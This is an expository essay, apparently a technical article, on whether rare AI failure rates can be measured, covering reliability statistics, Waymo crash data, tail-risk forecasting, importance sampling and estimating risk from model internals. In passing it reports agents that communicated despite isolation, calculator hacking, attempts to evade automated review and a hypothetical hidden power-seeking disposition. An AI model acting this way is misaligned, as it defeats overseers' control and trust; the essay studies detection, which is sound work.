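| First failure occurs on | Further demands required without a failure |
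|---|---|
| Demand 1 | 6,634 |
| Demand 1,000 | 5,635 |
| Demand 2,033 | 4,602 |
| Demand 4,602 | 2,033 |

The requirements start from 4,602 rather than 4,603 because of a small difference in the statistical method. They assume that the fix doesn't introduce a worse fault, which is risky to assume when the fix is another round of training. An AI developer that retrains a model after every failed test and restarts the count will eventually get a clean result, perhaps by luck.

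### From a clean record to a prediction

Littlewood and Wright also warned engineers not to treat 99% confidence as near certainty. If there is a 1% chance that the failure rate exceeds one in 1,000, the rate in that case could be anywhere from just above one in 1,000 to 100%. People need to know how likely the system is to run for the next year without failing.

In 1993, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini had used Bayesian statistics, in which evidence updates an initial belief, to show how little a clean record reveals about the future. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, and *n* uses have gone by without a failure, the probability that the next *m* will also be free of failures is

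(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

When *m* equals *n*, this probability is almost exactly one half. A system that has run for ten years without failing therefore has only an even chance of running for another ten without failing, and it would need 990 failure-free years to have a 99% chance. A model that passed three billion tests would have an even chance of giving the next three billion replies without a failure, and a service that gives a billion replies a day would reach that number in three days.

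The result depends heavily on what one believes before testing. If all failure rates are considered equally likely, the chance that the rate is below one in a billion starts at one in a billion. Someone with good reason to expect a reliable system would start with a less pessimistic belief and predict a lower failure rate from the same test. But the extra confidence would come from that reason, which the test couldn't replace.

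### What Waymo's mileage establishes

Self-driving cars have the most extensive public record of any learned system in a dangerous job. Kalra and Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that companies would have to drive hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to demonstrate how reliably the cars avoid deaths and injuries. This would have taken the fleets of the time tens or hundreds of years.

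The amount of testing needed depends on the claim. American roads have a little more than one death per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive almost 300 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than that. Showing a modest improvement takes much longer. Over five billion miles, human drivers might have 50 deaths, and a fleet that was 20% safer might have 40. Chance alone commonly changes a count of that size by six or more, so five billion miles would barely be enough to tell them apart.

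Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It reports 55 fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, a 95% reduction. This implies about three such crashes instead of 58. A count of three has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 8.8, so if the estimate for human drivers is right, the reduction is probably at least 85%. Waymo also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

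The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, and Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* says the company doesn't yet have enough miles to separate them. If there had been no deaths, the upper limit on the death rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the national average. But federal crash reports from June 2025 to May 2026 include one death, according to Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and was hit by another vehicle. Counting one death, regardless of fault, raises the upper limit to about 1.75.

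The injury figures have some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organization funded by insurers, found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile in 50 million Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. However, Auto.cz's *Waymo hlásí o 82 % méně nehod se zraněním* points out that this older, smaller sample can't verify the percentages for all 271 million miles. According to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey said current crash reporting isn't good enough to continuously monitor a large-scale expansion.

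The record also covers a limited set of conditions. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways, and the cities in it get practically no snow. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to improve how its cars handle construction sites. A hundred million failure-free miles on city streets wouldn't have shown whether the cars could handle construction sites on freeways.

### Can many copies gather the evidence faster?

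Butler and Finelli arrived at 114 years by assuming 10,000 copies of an expensive machine, but an AI company with enough chips can run a million copies of a model. Three billion hour-long agent runs would take 342,000 years one after another, but a million copies could finish them in 125 days. Because the copies have identical weights, every result is evidence about the same model. For a rate of one in a billion, parallel testing largely overcomes the objection that testing would take too long.

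Small conventional programs are even easier to test in bulk. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, describes a system that tested a control algorithm at 320 cases per second on each processor core. With 32 cores, it could try every combination of three 8-bit numbers and three on/off switches, about 134 million inputs, within a day. If every input passes, the developer doesn't need to know which ones are common. For larger programs, Ashmore argues that millions of tests are still practical if an automatic check can tell right answers from wrong ones and the developer knows how common different inputs are.

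A language model can have far too many possible conversations to test them all, and nobody has a complete specification of which replies are correct. Running more copies of the model also doesn't extend the period that the test covers. A million agents working for one month encounter that month's web pages, software and news. The test can't include a type of scam invented a year later, or show what an agent would do after accumulating notes for a year.

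Real use accumulates interactions even faster than testing does. ChatGPT's consumer plans handled three billion messages about every 27 hours in June 2025, and those messages were by definition representative of real use. But a catastrophe during real use would do real harm, so a company that relies on this evidence has to accept the risk before knowing how large it is.

Evidence for a modest failure rate is still useful. Ashmore describes a system that fails if part C fails, or if software A and mechanical part B both fail. B's failure rate is 10^-2 and C's is 10^-5. Engineers sometimes assume an implausibly low rate for software, such as 10^-31, which makes C look like the only problem. If they can justify only 10^-2 for the software, A and B together contribute 10^-4, ten times as much as C, so they should work on A and B first.

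### Arguing that a fault is absent

Instead of showing that a program fails very rarely, a developer can argue that it probably contains no fault of a particular kind. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, set out how these two claims are related. If the probability that the program has no such fault is *P*, then the chance that it survives any number of uses without that failure is at least *P*, because a program without the fault can't fail in that way. The chance of survival at a fixed failure rate, by contrast, falls toward zero as use grows:

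| System and lifetime use | Chance of no failures at a rate of 10^-3 | At 10^-7 | At 10^-9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection system, 60 demands | 94% | 99.9994% | Virtually certain |
| Airliner system, 3.6 million flights | About 0 | 70% | 99.6% |
| Car system, 3 billion trips | About 0 | About 0 | 5% |

A 90% probability that the fault is absent would guarantee at least a 90% chance of survival in every row. For a car, that is a stronger guarantee than proof of a one-in-a-billion failure rate would give.

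Bertolino and Strigini thought such a claim plausible only in limited cases. The program might do something very simple in a few carefully checked lines of code, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, or the claim might concern only one type of failure that a formal proof rules out. They accepted that most large programs have a negligible chance of being free of defects.

They also wanted some realistic testing, however strong the argument was, because a program that has a fault may fail often. The Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a bug that had more than a 1% chance of causing an error at startup. The Ariane 5 rocket's guidance system had a defect that was certain to destroy the mission, so one realistic test would have revealed it.

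A language model is much more complex than a few simple lines of code. It usually gives every possible next token some probability, so in principle it can produce any harmful text. The argument fits the software around a model better. A developer could write a short program that rejects every payment above $1,000 and prove that it works whatever the model outputs. The proof would cover only payments that go through that program. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but the agents still found a way to exchange messages.

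For the model itself, the claim might be that it lacks a dangerous disposition, such as a hidden policy of seizing power when it gets the chance. If we were 99% certain of that, the risk from such a policy would be at most 1%, however many people used the model. But 1% is still 100 times a tolerated risk of 10^-4, and it isn't clear what evidence could raise the certainty to 99.99%.

### Combining tests with earlier evidence

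*Conservative Bayesian inference* lets an assessor combine a failure-free test with a limited prior belief. Ordinary Bayesian statistics requires a probability for every possible failure rate, which nobody can honestly supply. In the conservative version, the assessor supplies only part of that information, such as the probability that the fault is absent, and then makes the most pessimistic assumption consistent with it.

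Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the fault is absent. If it is present, the failure rate is some unknown *q*. After *n* uses without a failure, the probability of another *m* without one is

[θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)^(*n* + *m*)] / [θ + (1 − θ)(1 − *q*)^*n*]

The assessor then chooses the value of *q* that makes this as small as possible. A high *q* would probably have caused a failure during the test, and a very low *q* would rarely cause one later, so the worst value lies in between.

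| Prior probability that the fault is absent (θ) | Guaranteed chance of another *n* uses without failure | Guaranteed chance of another 100*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | None |
| 50% | 83% | 52% |
| 90% | 97% | 90.5% |
| 99% | 99.7% | 99.1% |

Testing helps most when future use is about as long as the test. Over a much longer period, the guarantee is little stronger than the assessor's initial belief, θ. A chatbot's use soon far exceeds any testing before its release, so the guarantee depends almost entirely on θ.

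Bertolino and Strigini suggested estimating this probability by counting how many similar programs from the same company were free of the fault, but they found that nobody was collecting the necessary statistics. An AI developer has few earlier models to count, and each may differ greatly from the last. If the developer starts by treating every possible rate of flawed releases as equally likely, and then sees no sign of a hidden disposition in ten releases, the probability that the next one is also free of it is 11/12, or about 92%. This assumes that someone would have noticed the disposition if any of the ten had it.

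### When a new model replaces the old one

OpenAI's simulation study covered four successive GPT-5 models in ChatGPT between August 2025 and March 2026. If a service handles a billion interactions a day and replaces its model after four months, each model completes about 120 billion interactions. Even if none of them failed, the company could show by the day it retired the model only that the failure rate was below 2.5 × 10^-11, which is 250,000 times the budget of 10^-16.

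How much of the evidence applies to the new model depends on the difference between the two:

new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + rate at which the new model fails where the old one would have succeeded

A developer could estimate the last term by giving both models the same inputs and looking for dangerous differences. But to extend a claim of one in a billion to the new model, that term must also be around one in a billion or less, so the developer would still need about three billion comparisons, despite the old model's record.

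With conventional software, engineers can sometimes avoid this by showing that an update affects only one part of a program and that the other parts can't depend on it. Training gives no such assurance, because adjusting the weights to improve one behavior can change others. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, for example, the rate of calculator hacking tripled. Waymo's total has a similar weakness, because it combines the miles from every version of the software that has driven since 2019. Only 50 million of those miles date from the second quarter of 2026. Alone, they would support an upper limit of six deaths per 100 million miles at best.

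Evidence transfers best when a model's weights, the surrounding software and how the model is used all stay the same, as when a company only adds servers. A change in the surrounding software can matter. Most of OpenAI's largest forecasting errors for GPT-5.4 came from differences between the test environment and ChatGPT, although the weights were the same.

Some evidence isn't about the model and can still apply after the model is replaced. For instance, the share of users who ask for help with weapons won't necessarily change when the company installs a new version, though users may ask for more if the new model is more capable. Tests of a separate filter also remain useful if the filter stays the same. But Ladkin and Littlewood's condition about identical inputs applies to the filter too, and its inputs are the model's outputs. If the new model phrases harmful advice differently, or writes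 it in a programming language that the old one rarely used, nobody has tested the filter on such outputs.

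## Can the rate of an unseen failure be estimated from a small sample?

An ordinary test counts a refusal as a success whether the model had a one in 100 chance of complying or one in a trillion. Researchers can often tell these cases apart by measuring each query's elicitation probability, which is its chance of producing the failure. A test that samples a single reply will almost certainly miss a failure with a one in 10,000 chance, but measuring that chance reveals the risk.

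Some researchers extrapolate from the riskiest queries in a small test to the even riskier ones that a much larger set would contain. Others deliberately make the failure more common, count it, and correct for the increase. Both methods can estimate rates that would take far too long to count directly, but the estimates are hard to check for the same reason.

### Extending a line from the riskiest queries

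The riskiest of 10,000 queries will usually be more dangerous than the riskiest of 1,000. Anthropic's forecasting method works if this increase is regular. It converts each elicitation probability *p* into an *elicitation score*:

score = −ln(−ln *p*)

Higher probabilities have higher scores. One in a million scores −2.63 and one in 10,000 scores −2.22, so the scale squeezes very different probabilities into a narrow range.

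The choice of scale comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the share of values above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so a graph of the logarithm of that share is a straight line. Anthropic assumes that elicitation scores follow this pattern, partly by analogy with the regular way in which language models improve with more training. It fits the line to the ten highest scores in the test:

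ln(share of queries scoring above *s*) = *as* + *b*

Here *a* is negative. If one query in *n* scores above *s*, the left side is −ln *n*, and solving for *s* gives

*s*(*n*) = −(ln *n* + *b*) / *a*

Anthropic's paper prints ln *n* − *b* instead of ln *n* + *b*, which appears to be a sign error. Converting the score back into a probability gives

−ln *p*(*n*) = *C* × *n*^(1/*a*)

where *C* = e^(*b*/*a*). Each tenfold increase in *n* therefore shrinks −ln *p* by the same proportion.

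Suppose the top 1% of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6, and the top 0.1% have at least 10^-4. Then −ln *p* falls from 13.8 to 9.2, a drop of one third, and the line predicts that it will fall by a third of its current value each time the top fraction shrinks tenfold.

| Top share of queries | −ln *p* | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.8 | 0.000001 | Test |
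| 1 in 1,000 | 9.2 | 0.0001 | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.1 | 0.002 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 4.1 | 0.017 | Forecast |
| 1 in 1 million | 2.7 | 0.065 | Forecast |

These numbers also show the sign error. With *a* = −5.68 and *b* = −19.5, which fit the two test results, the printed formula gives the top 1% of queries an elicitation probability of 99%, but the test result was one in a million.

Averaged over the whole fitted curve, the failure rate is about 1.3 in a million. A service that handled a million such queries would have a 74% chance of at least one failure, although even its riskiest query would probably fail less than one time in ten. A test that sampled one reply to each of 1,000 queries would have only about a 0.1% chance of producing a failure.

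Extending the line magnifies small errors in the test. If the top 0.1% of queries actually reached 3 × 10^-5 instead of 10^-4, the forecast for the top one in a million would fall from 6.5% to 1.2%. If they reached 3 × 10^-4, it would rise to 19%.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

Anthropic tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, using requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries about each substance. Anthropic then used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

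The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time in one comparison that used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. Some misses were very large. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or about 50-fold. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average.

An underestimate is worse than an overestimate, because it can lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The bell curve did worse because it depends mostly on ordinary queries, which reveal little about the most dangerous ones.

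For most of these experiments, Anthropic defined the failure as one exact sentence. A model's token probabilities give the chance of a particular sentence directly, so the researchers could check forecasts of probabilities far too small to measure by sampling. This definition excluded replies that gave the same dangerous information in different words. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, they sampled at least 100 whole replies to each query and looked for a keyword anywhere in the text. Their forecasts were off by a factor of about 1.5 on average. They also predicted whether the most effective query would succeed more than half the time, and were right in 75% of cases. A reply can contain the keyword without giving useful instructions, so this test was also approximate.

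Anthropic also tried the method on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, using 100,000 different sets of instructions. When none of the instructions in the small test had made the model prefer the bad answer, the forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by 14 percentage points on average. A model's choice between two written answers may not match what it would do as an agent.

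The researchers simulated the study's largest deployment, of 500,000 queries, by drawing repeatedly from the 100,000 they had, so it contained no query rarer than one in 100,000. Going from 1,000 queries to a billion takes six tenfold steps, and the experiments covered about three, although Anthropic argues that forecasting for billions of queries would require only slightly more extrapolation on a logarithmic graph. The researchers also noticed that overestimates grew with the length of the forecast when they used the forecasts to plan red-teaming.

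All of this assumes that users send the same mix of queries as in the test. Even then, the line can miss a rare phrase that always makes the model fail. If one query in ten million contains such a phrase, a test of 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of including it. Without it, the ten highest scores will be the same as if the phrase were harmless.

### Counting failures in a less safe model

Forecasts of this kind need elicitation probabilities to start from, and measuring a very low one can take millions of replies. *Importance sampling* reduces the number. Instead of sampling from the model they want to measure, testers sample from one that fails more often, then give each failure a weight to correct for the difference. If *P*(*y*) is the probability of reply *y* under the original model and *Q*(*y*) is its probability under the other one, the estimate from *k* replies is

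estimated μ(*x*) = (1/*k*) × Σ Φ(*y_i*) × *P*(*y_i*) / *Q*(*y_i*)

where Φ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Suppose the original model fails once in 10,000 replies and the less safe one fails half the time. If every failing reply is 5,000 times as likely under the less safe model, each failure gets a weight of 1/5,000. In 1,000 replies there will be about 500 failures, with a total weight of 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 10^-4. A tester who sampled 1,000 replies from the original model would have a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all.

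In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of rare failures using a temporarily altered version of each model they tested. The altered version had to fail often but stay close enough to the original to fail in similar ways. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than direct sampling, and 500 replies were enough to estimate probabilities around one in 10,000.

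They first showed why such estimates matter by asking five small models the same 313 harmful questions many times, without jailbreaks.

| Model | Questions answered harmfully in its single most likely reply | Questions answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
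| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For about three questions in four, someone who kept asking it would probably get a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B within 10,000 attempts, even though the model would look almost perfectly safe in a test with one reply per question.

The grader, another language model, may have flagged some of these answers by mistake. If it did so for one harmless reply in 10,000, that alone would make 63% of questions appear to have a harmful answer. The low figure for Olmo-3-7B suggests that false alarms were rarer than this. If they were spread evenly over the questions, they affected at most about two in 100,000 of that model's replies. But the grader may make more mistakes on other models' replies.

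### How much does the wording matter?

Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. These rewordings could change the probability of a harmful answer by several powers of ten.

One question was how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10^-12 with the original wording and 1.5 × 10^-3, or 300 million times higher, with the most effective of the 25 rewordings. For Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate rose from 1.4 × 10^-7 to 1.4 × 10^-3. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate for the original wording was exactly zero, but one rewording produced a harmful answer 14% of the time.

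The worst of 25 cases exaggerates the typical effect. Still, a single risky wording can account for nearly all the risk from a request, so a developer who measures one wording very precisely may learn almost nothing about the risk from users who ask the same thing differently.

Angell and colleagues therefore estimated the elicitation probability for thousands of rewordings and used 30% of them to predict the worst risks among the rest. If a share *F* of queries have elicitation probabilities no higher than some threshold, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds it is 1 − *F*^*n*. Their predictions were accurate, but they had divided the rewordings at random, so rewordings of most questions probably appeared in both groups. The result is therefore better evidence about new wordings than about new questions.

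### Can anyone check an estimate of one in a trillion?

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary replies to each question. If all 10,000 are harmless, the rate is probably below 3 × 10^-4, but it could be 10^-6 or 5 × 10^-12. At the lower rate, it would take 200 billion replies on average to see one failure. Direct sampling does support the high estimates for the rewordings, because failures appeared there after fewer attempts.

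The check is also weak for less extreme rates. The researchers left out questions for which the 10,000 replies contained no harmful answer. A question with a true rate of 10^-5 has a 90% chance of being left out. If it is kept, its measured rate is at least ten times too high, because even one harmful answer in 10,000 is a rate of 10^-4. At these rates, an error in either method could explain a disagreement between them.

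Yang and colleagues studied much rarer events by choosing ones whose true probabilities they could establish independently. One family of events was defined by whether particular tokens appeared in the output. They trained a copy of the model to produce each event more often, while limiting how far it drifted from the original. The training used a signal that rises as the output gets closer to the event, so they could start without having seen a failure.

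The tests covered more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. The rarest had a probability of about one in a billion. For token events with probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-7, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even counting the training of the copy. On GPT-2, once the copy was trained, 128 samples were enough to estimate the probability of events rarer than 10^-7 to within a factor of about 16 in 95% of runs, averaged over events.

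A 16-fold error is acceptable when the alternative is not knowing whether the rate is one in a million or one in a trillion. But a particular token appearing in GPT-2's output is a much simpler event than an agent deleting a database.

Longer outputs also make importance sampling less stable. The weight of a reply is the product of the probability ratios for all its tokens. If the two models differ by 5% on each of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight changes by a factor of about 17,000. The weight changes less if the differences partly cancel, but an agent run can be thousands of times longer than such a reply. A few runs with very large weights could then determine the whole estimate.

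### Other ways to find rare replies

A developer that has just trained a model to be safer can compare it with the version from before that training. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) used the difference between the two versions to adjust the safer model so that a suppressed failure became common again. They then estimated how fast the failure rate changed with the size of the adjustment and extrapolated that trend back to the unadjusted model.

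In one example, a programming task requires the model to compare two secret codes without leaking information through how long the comparison takes. The model fails if it uses a plain equality check. A sample of 2,000 replies from the safer model usually contained no failures, but in a strongly adjusted version 124 of 1,024 replies failed, or 12%. The safer model was 5.5 steps away from that version, where one step is the size of the change made by the safety training. If each step divided the failure rate by five (an invented figure), the safer model would fail about 1.7 times in 100,000 replies. If each step divided it by four, the model would fail 5.9 times in 100,000, so the estimate depends heavily on how much the failure rate falls with each step.

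In 41 comparisons with direct measurements, 37 of the paper's estimates were within a factor of three. For versions of Qwen3-8B, the method could estimate failure rates as low as about one in 100,000 from around 1,000 graded replies, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands. The paper contrasts this with OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that 0.0% of samples showed attempts to get around an automatic review. Such a result sets only an upper limit on the failure rate.

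*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) estimated, without building a second model, how often TinyStories-8M wrote something very hard to read. TinyStories-8M is a tiny model trained on simple children's stories. A program cut a story at a random point and had the model write a new ending. The program was more likely to keep the new version if the text had become harder to read. After hundreds of thousands of edits, it reached stories that direct sampling almost never produced, and a statistical correction was used to estimate how rare they were.

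The search found a failure few people would have thought to look for. In some of the least readable stories, the model repeated a syllable dozens of times, as in a character's name that began "Trurururu". The model gave this text a fairly high probability even though nothing like it would appear in a children's book.

Dorman and colleagues compared their results with about four million ordinary stories, too few to verify the rarest results. Their method needs nothing from the model except its replies, but it also requires a score that rises gradually as a failure gets closer. Readability provides such a score, but "deleted the database" is either true or false, so someone would first have to design a graded substitute. When Yang and colleagues tried the approach on their own events, it found none of those with probabilities below about 10^-5. They attribute this to the method's small edits,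 which rarely lead from one kind of text to a completely different one.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) also sample only from the original model, but they pause it partway through its replies. They copy unfinished replies that look likely to end in a failure and drop some of the others, adjusting the replies' weights so that their total weight stays the same.

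Suppose 100 unfinished replies each have a weight of 0.01, and two of them look dangerous. The program might make a total of 50 copies of those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and keep 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196. If five of the copies end in failure and none of the other replies do, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004 = 0.002. Liu and colleagues proved that the estimate is correct on average however the program groups the replies. Good grouping makes it less variable. They used the model's internal activity to decide which replies looked dangerous, and report that the method was more efficient than direct sampling on several safety tasks.

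### Searching for the risky queries

Other methods look for failures across different inputs instead of across different replies to one input. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied school-level math problems built from nine templates. A program changed the names and numbers in each template to produce about 100,000 versions of the problem.

A few values caused most of the failures. In one template, a juggler has 168 balls, half of them are golf balls, and some fraction of the golf balls are blue. For the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b, 82% of the failures on this template occurred when the fraction was 2/7. In one reply, the model correctly found 84 golf balls but then calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12 instead of 24.

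Kim and colleagues wrote a program that learned which values caused failures, tested those more often, and reweighted the results to correct for the uneven testing. At best, this method needed 156 times fewer replies than random testing. Most reductions were less than 20-fold, and there was almost none when a model's failures were spread evenly over the problems. The failure rates were mostly between 0.01% and 1%, above the 0.001% implied by the "five nines" in the paper's title. When no failures appeared, the researchers could only conclude that the rate was below 5.3 in a million.

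They also took a majority vote among up to 24 replies to each problem. This removed random slips and left the mistakes a model makes consistently, which are easier to find. A chatbot normally gives one reply, so its users get the random slips too.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, tested commercial models that they could use only by sending prompts and reading the results. Their method, RARETRAP, approaches a rare failure through a series of milder ones. To estimate how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would write at least 20,000 tokens, they started with 1,000 random prompts and kept the tenth that produced the longest output, which was at least 878 tokens long. They varied those prompts, again kept the top tenth, and repeated the process. The estimate is the product of the shares:

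0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10^-4

This took 3,700 prompts, in which direct sampling would have found about one such output.

The rate applies to very artificial prompts. RARETRAP builds them from random points in the vocabulary of a small model, and Anthropic's safety filter initially blocked 73% of them. Using a different small model changed some estimates by up to a hundredfold. Eshra and colleagues say their figures are for comparing models under the same conditions and don't estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

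| Method | Access needed | Models tested | How low it was tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Model weights | Five small open-weight models | About 10^-4, with 10,000 direct samples per question |
| Yang and colleagues | Model weights | GPT-2 Small, Gemma-2 2.6B | About 10^-9, with independent reference values |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities before and after safety training | Versions of Qwen3-8B | About 10^-5, with direct measurements |
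| Dorman and colleagues | Replies | TinyStories-8M | As far as four million direct samples allow |
| Liu and colleagues | Unfinished replies and internal activity | Small and large language models | Several safety tasks |
| Kim and colleagues | Replies | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | About 10^-4 |
| Eshra and colleagues | Replies | Ten open-weight models, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Lowest estimate about 2 × 10^-4, with direct checks of four cases |

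The most accurate estimates of very rare events are for the smallest models and the simplest events. For the two commercial flagships in the table, the behavior measured was excessive length, and the rates were at least a million times higher than a budget of 10^-10 per dangerous interaction. Unless the developer provides more access, an outside auditor has to rely on methods that need only the model's replies.

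To estimate the failure rate in actual use, a developer would also need to average μ(*x*) over a representative sample of real queries, because an estimate for one query or one artificial set of prompts doesn't measure that rate. The average would leave out any group of queries missing from the sample.

### Failures that the search never reaches

All these methods count a kind of failure as absent if their sampling never produces it. With importance sampling, this can make the estimated failure rate far too low.

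Suppose a model can fail in two ways. It gives dangerous medical advice once in a million replies, and it writes code with a serious security hole nine times in a million, so its total failure rate is 10 in a million. A tester samples 1,000 replies from an altered version that gives the dangerous advice half the time but writes the insecure code only once in ten million replies. The sample will almost certainly contain many cases of dangerous advice and no insecure code. The estimate will be one in a million, a tenth of the true rate.

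Averaged over all possible samples, the estimate is still exactly right, but nearly every tester gets an answer that is ten times too low. In about one in 10,000 attempts, the sample includes the faulty code. Since that code is 90 times as likely under the original model, it gets a weight of 90, and the estimated failure rate jumps to 9%, which is thousands of times too high.

The usual warning signs don't reveal failures that are missing from the sample. Testers often calculate an *effective sample size*, which falls when a few replies have much larger weights than the rest, but this calculation includes only the replies that were sampled. In this example, the 500 or so cases of bad advice could all have similar weights, so the sample would look excellent despite the missing failures.

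Reichherzer and colleagues saw a version of this problem in their programming tests. Reweighting was more accurate for short expressions, which could go wrong in only one way. Longer functions could go wrong in several ways. The adjusted model didn't always reproduce all of them, and reweighting's estimates were sometimes far off. Extrapolating the trend from a less extreme adjustment avoided the largest errors. A language model usually gives every possible text some probability, so the estimate of exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B probably has a similar cause.

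The way a model is made less safe determines which failures become more common. An altered version that no longer refuses harmful requests will answer many more of them, but it won't necessarily be more likely to delete a hospital's records. Some methods need examples of a failure to build the altered version, which favors failures people already know about. If a model has a backdoor, making the model less cautious in general may not activate it.

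Comparing several methods that search for failures in different ways can show that one of them has missed some. If one method gives a rate of 10^-8 and another gives 10^-5, the lower estimate probably leaves out some failures. Agreement is weaker evidence that nothing was missed, because the methods may share the same grader, prompts and idea of what a failure looks like.

A developer can still combine these estimates with ordinary testing. If *n* direct tests contain no failure of any kind that the search missed, then, with 95% confidence in the last term,

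total failure rate ≤ estimated rate of the failures found + 3/*n*

If a developer uses importance sampling to estimate the rate of known failures at one in a billion, and three million direct tests reveal no others, the developer can claim a total failure rate of about one in a million. This assumes that the estimate is accurate and that the grader would recognize an unfamiliar failure. Lowering the limit on the rate of other failures to one in a billion would take three billion direct tests, as many as the developer would have needed without importance sampling.

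## Can the rate be computed from the model's internals?

Importance sampling and similar methods can only measure the kinds of failure that turn up in their samples. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024), from the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, proposes to avoid this limit by calculating a failure rate from the model itself.

Its example is an AI assistant for engineers. Given a project description *x*, the model suggests an action *M*(*x*). A second system, the *catastrophe detector* *C*, outputs 1 if the action would cause large-scale harm and 0 if it wouldn't. The goal is to estimate

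P(*C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1), for inputs *x* drawn from a distribution *D*

without finding any *x* that makes the detector output 1.

A developer would use such a detector during training to try to drive the estimated probability down, rather than after release to block every action that triggers it. The Center assumes that checking every action after release would cost too much. It adds that in an emergency with no safe alternative, blocking an action could itself be catastrophic.

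*D* can describe how a red team searches for catastrophic inputs. Even if the team never finds one, each attempt may have had a one-in-a-trillion chance of finding one, and the Center wants to estimate that chance.

### Passing a distribution through the layers

A neural network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, known as activations, combines them using the weights, and applies a simple rule to the results. One common rule, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. An ordinary test sends one input at a time through the layers, whereas the Center would send through a description of all the inputs at once:

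1. Start with a description of the input distribution.
2. For each layer, calculate an approximate description of its outputs from the description of its inputs.
3. Treat the detector as extra layers at the end, and read off the probability that its final output is 1.

The simplest version describes the activations with a Gaussian distribution, a bell curve in many dimensions. A Gaussian is fully determined by the mean of each activation and the covariance of each pair, which measures how much the two rise and fall together. The distribution is usually no longer Gaussian after a layer such as ReLU, so the method keeps only the new means and covariances. This gives the Gaussian closest to the real distribution by a standard measure.

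The closest Gaussian can still badly misestimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a neuron's input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the detector fires if the neuron's output exceeds 5. ReLU doesn't change positive numbers, so the true probability of firing is about 2.9 in 10 million. The output has a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.58. A Gaussian with those values exceeds 5 about 1.6 times in 10^15, so the estimate is about 180 million times too low, even though its mean and variance are right. The error is usually smaller when the next layer adds up many roughly independent neurons, because such sums are close to Gaussian.

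The Alignment Research Center also considered describing activations as a sum of *features*, patterns that switch on independently of one another. Researchers usually learn features from samples of a model's activity, but a feature that matters only in catastrophes may never appear in a sample. The Center worked out how to fit features by calculation instead, but this fit still favors features that describe typical behavior. It could leave out a "lethality" feature, which might be very useful for predicting catastrophes but almost useless for describing ordinary requests. The Center had not found a measure of fit that solves this problem.

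### Twenty features and a common cause

Features could reveal a very low failure rate. In the Center's example, the detector fires only when an action is extreme in 20 specific ways at once. Researchers find one feature in the model that produces each of them, and each feature is active on one input in 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are active is

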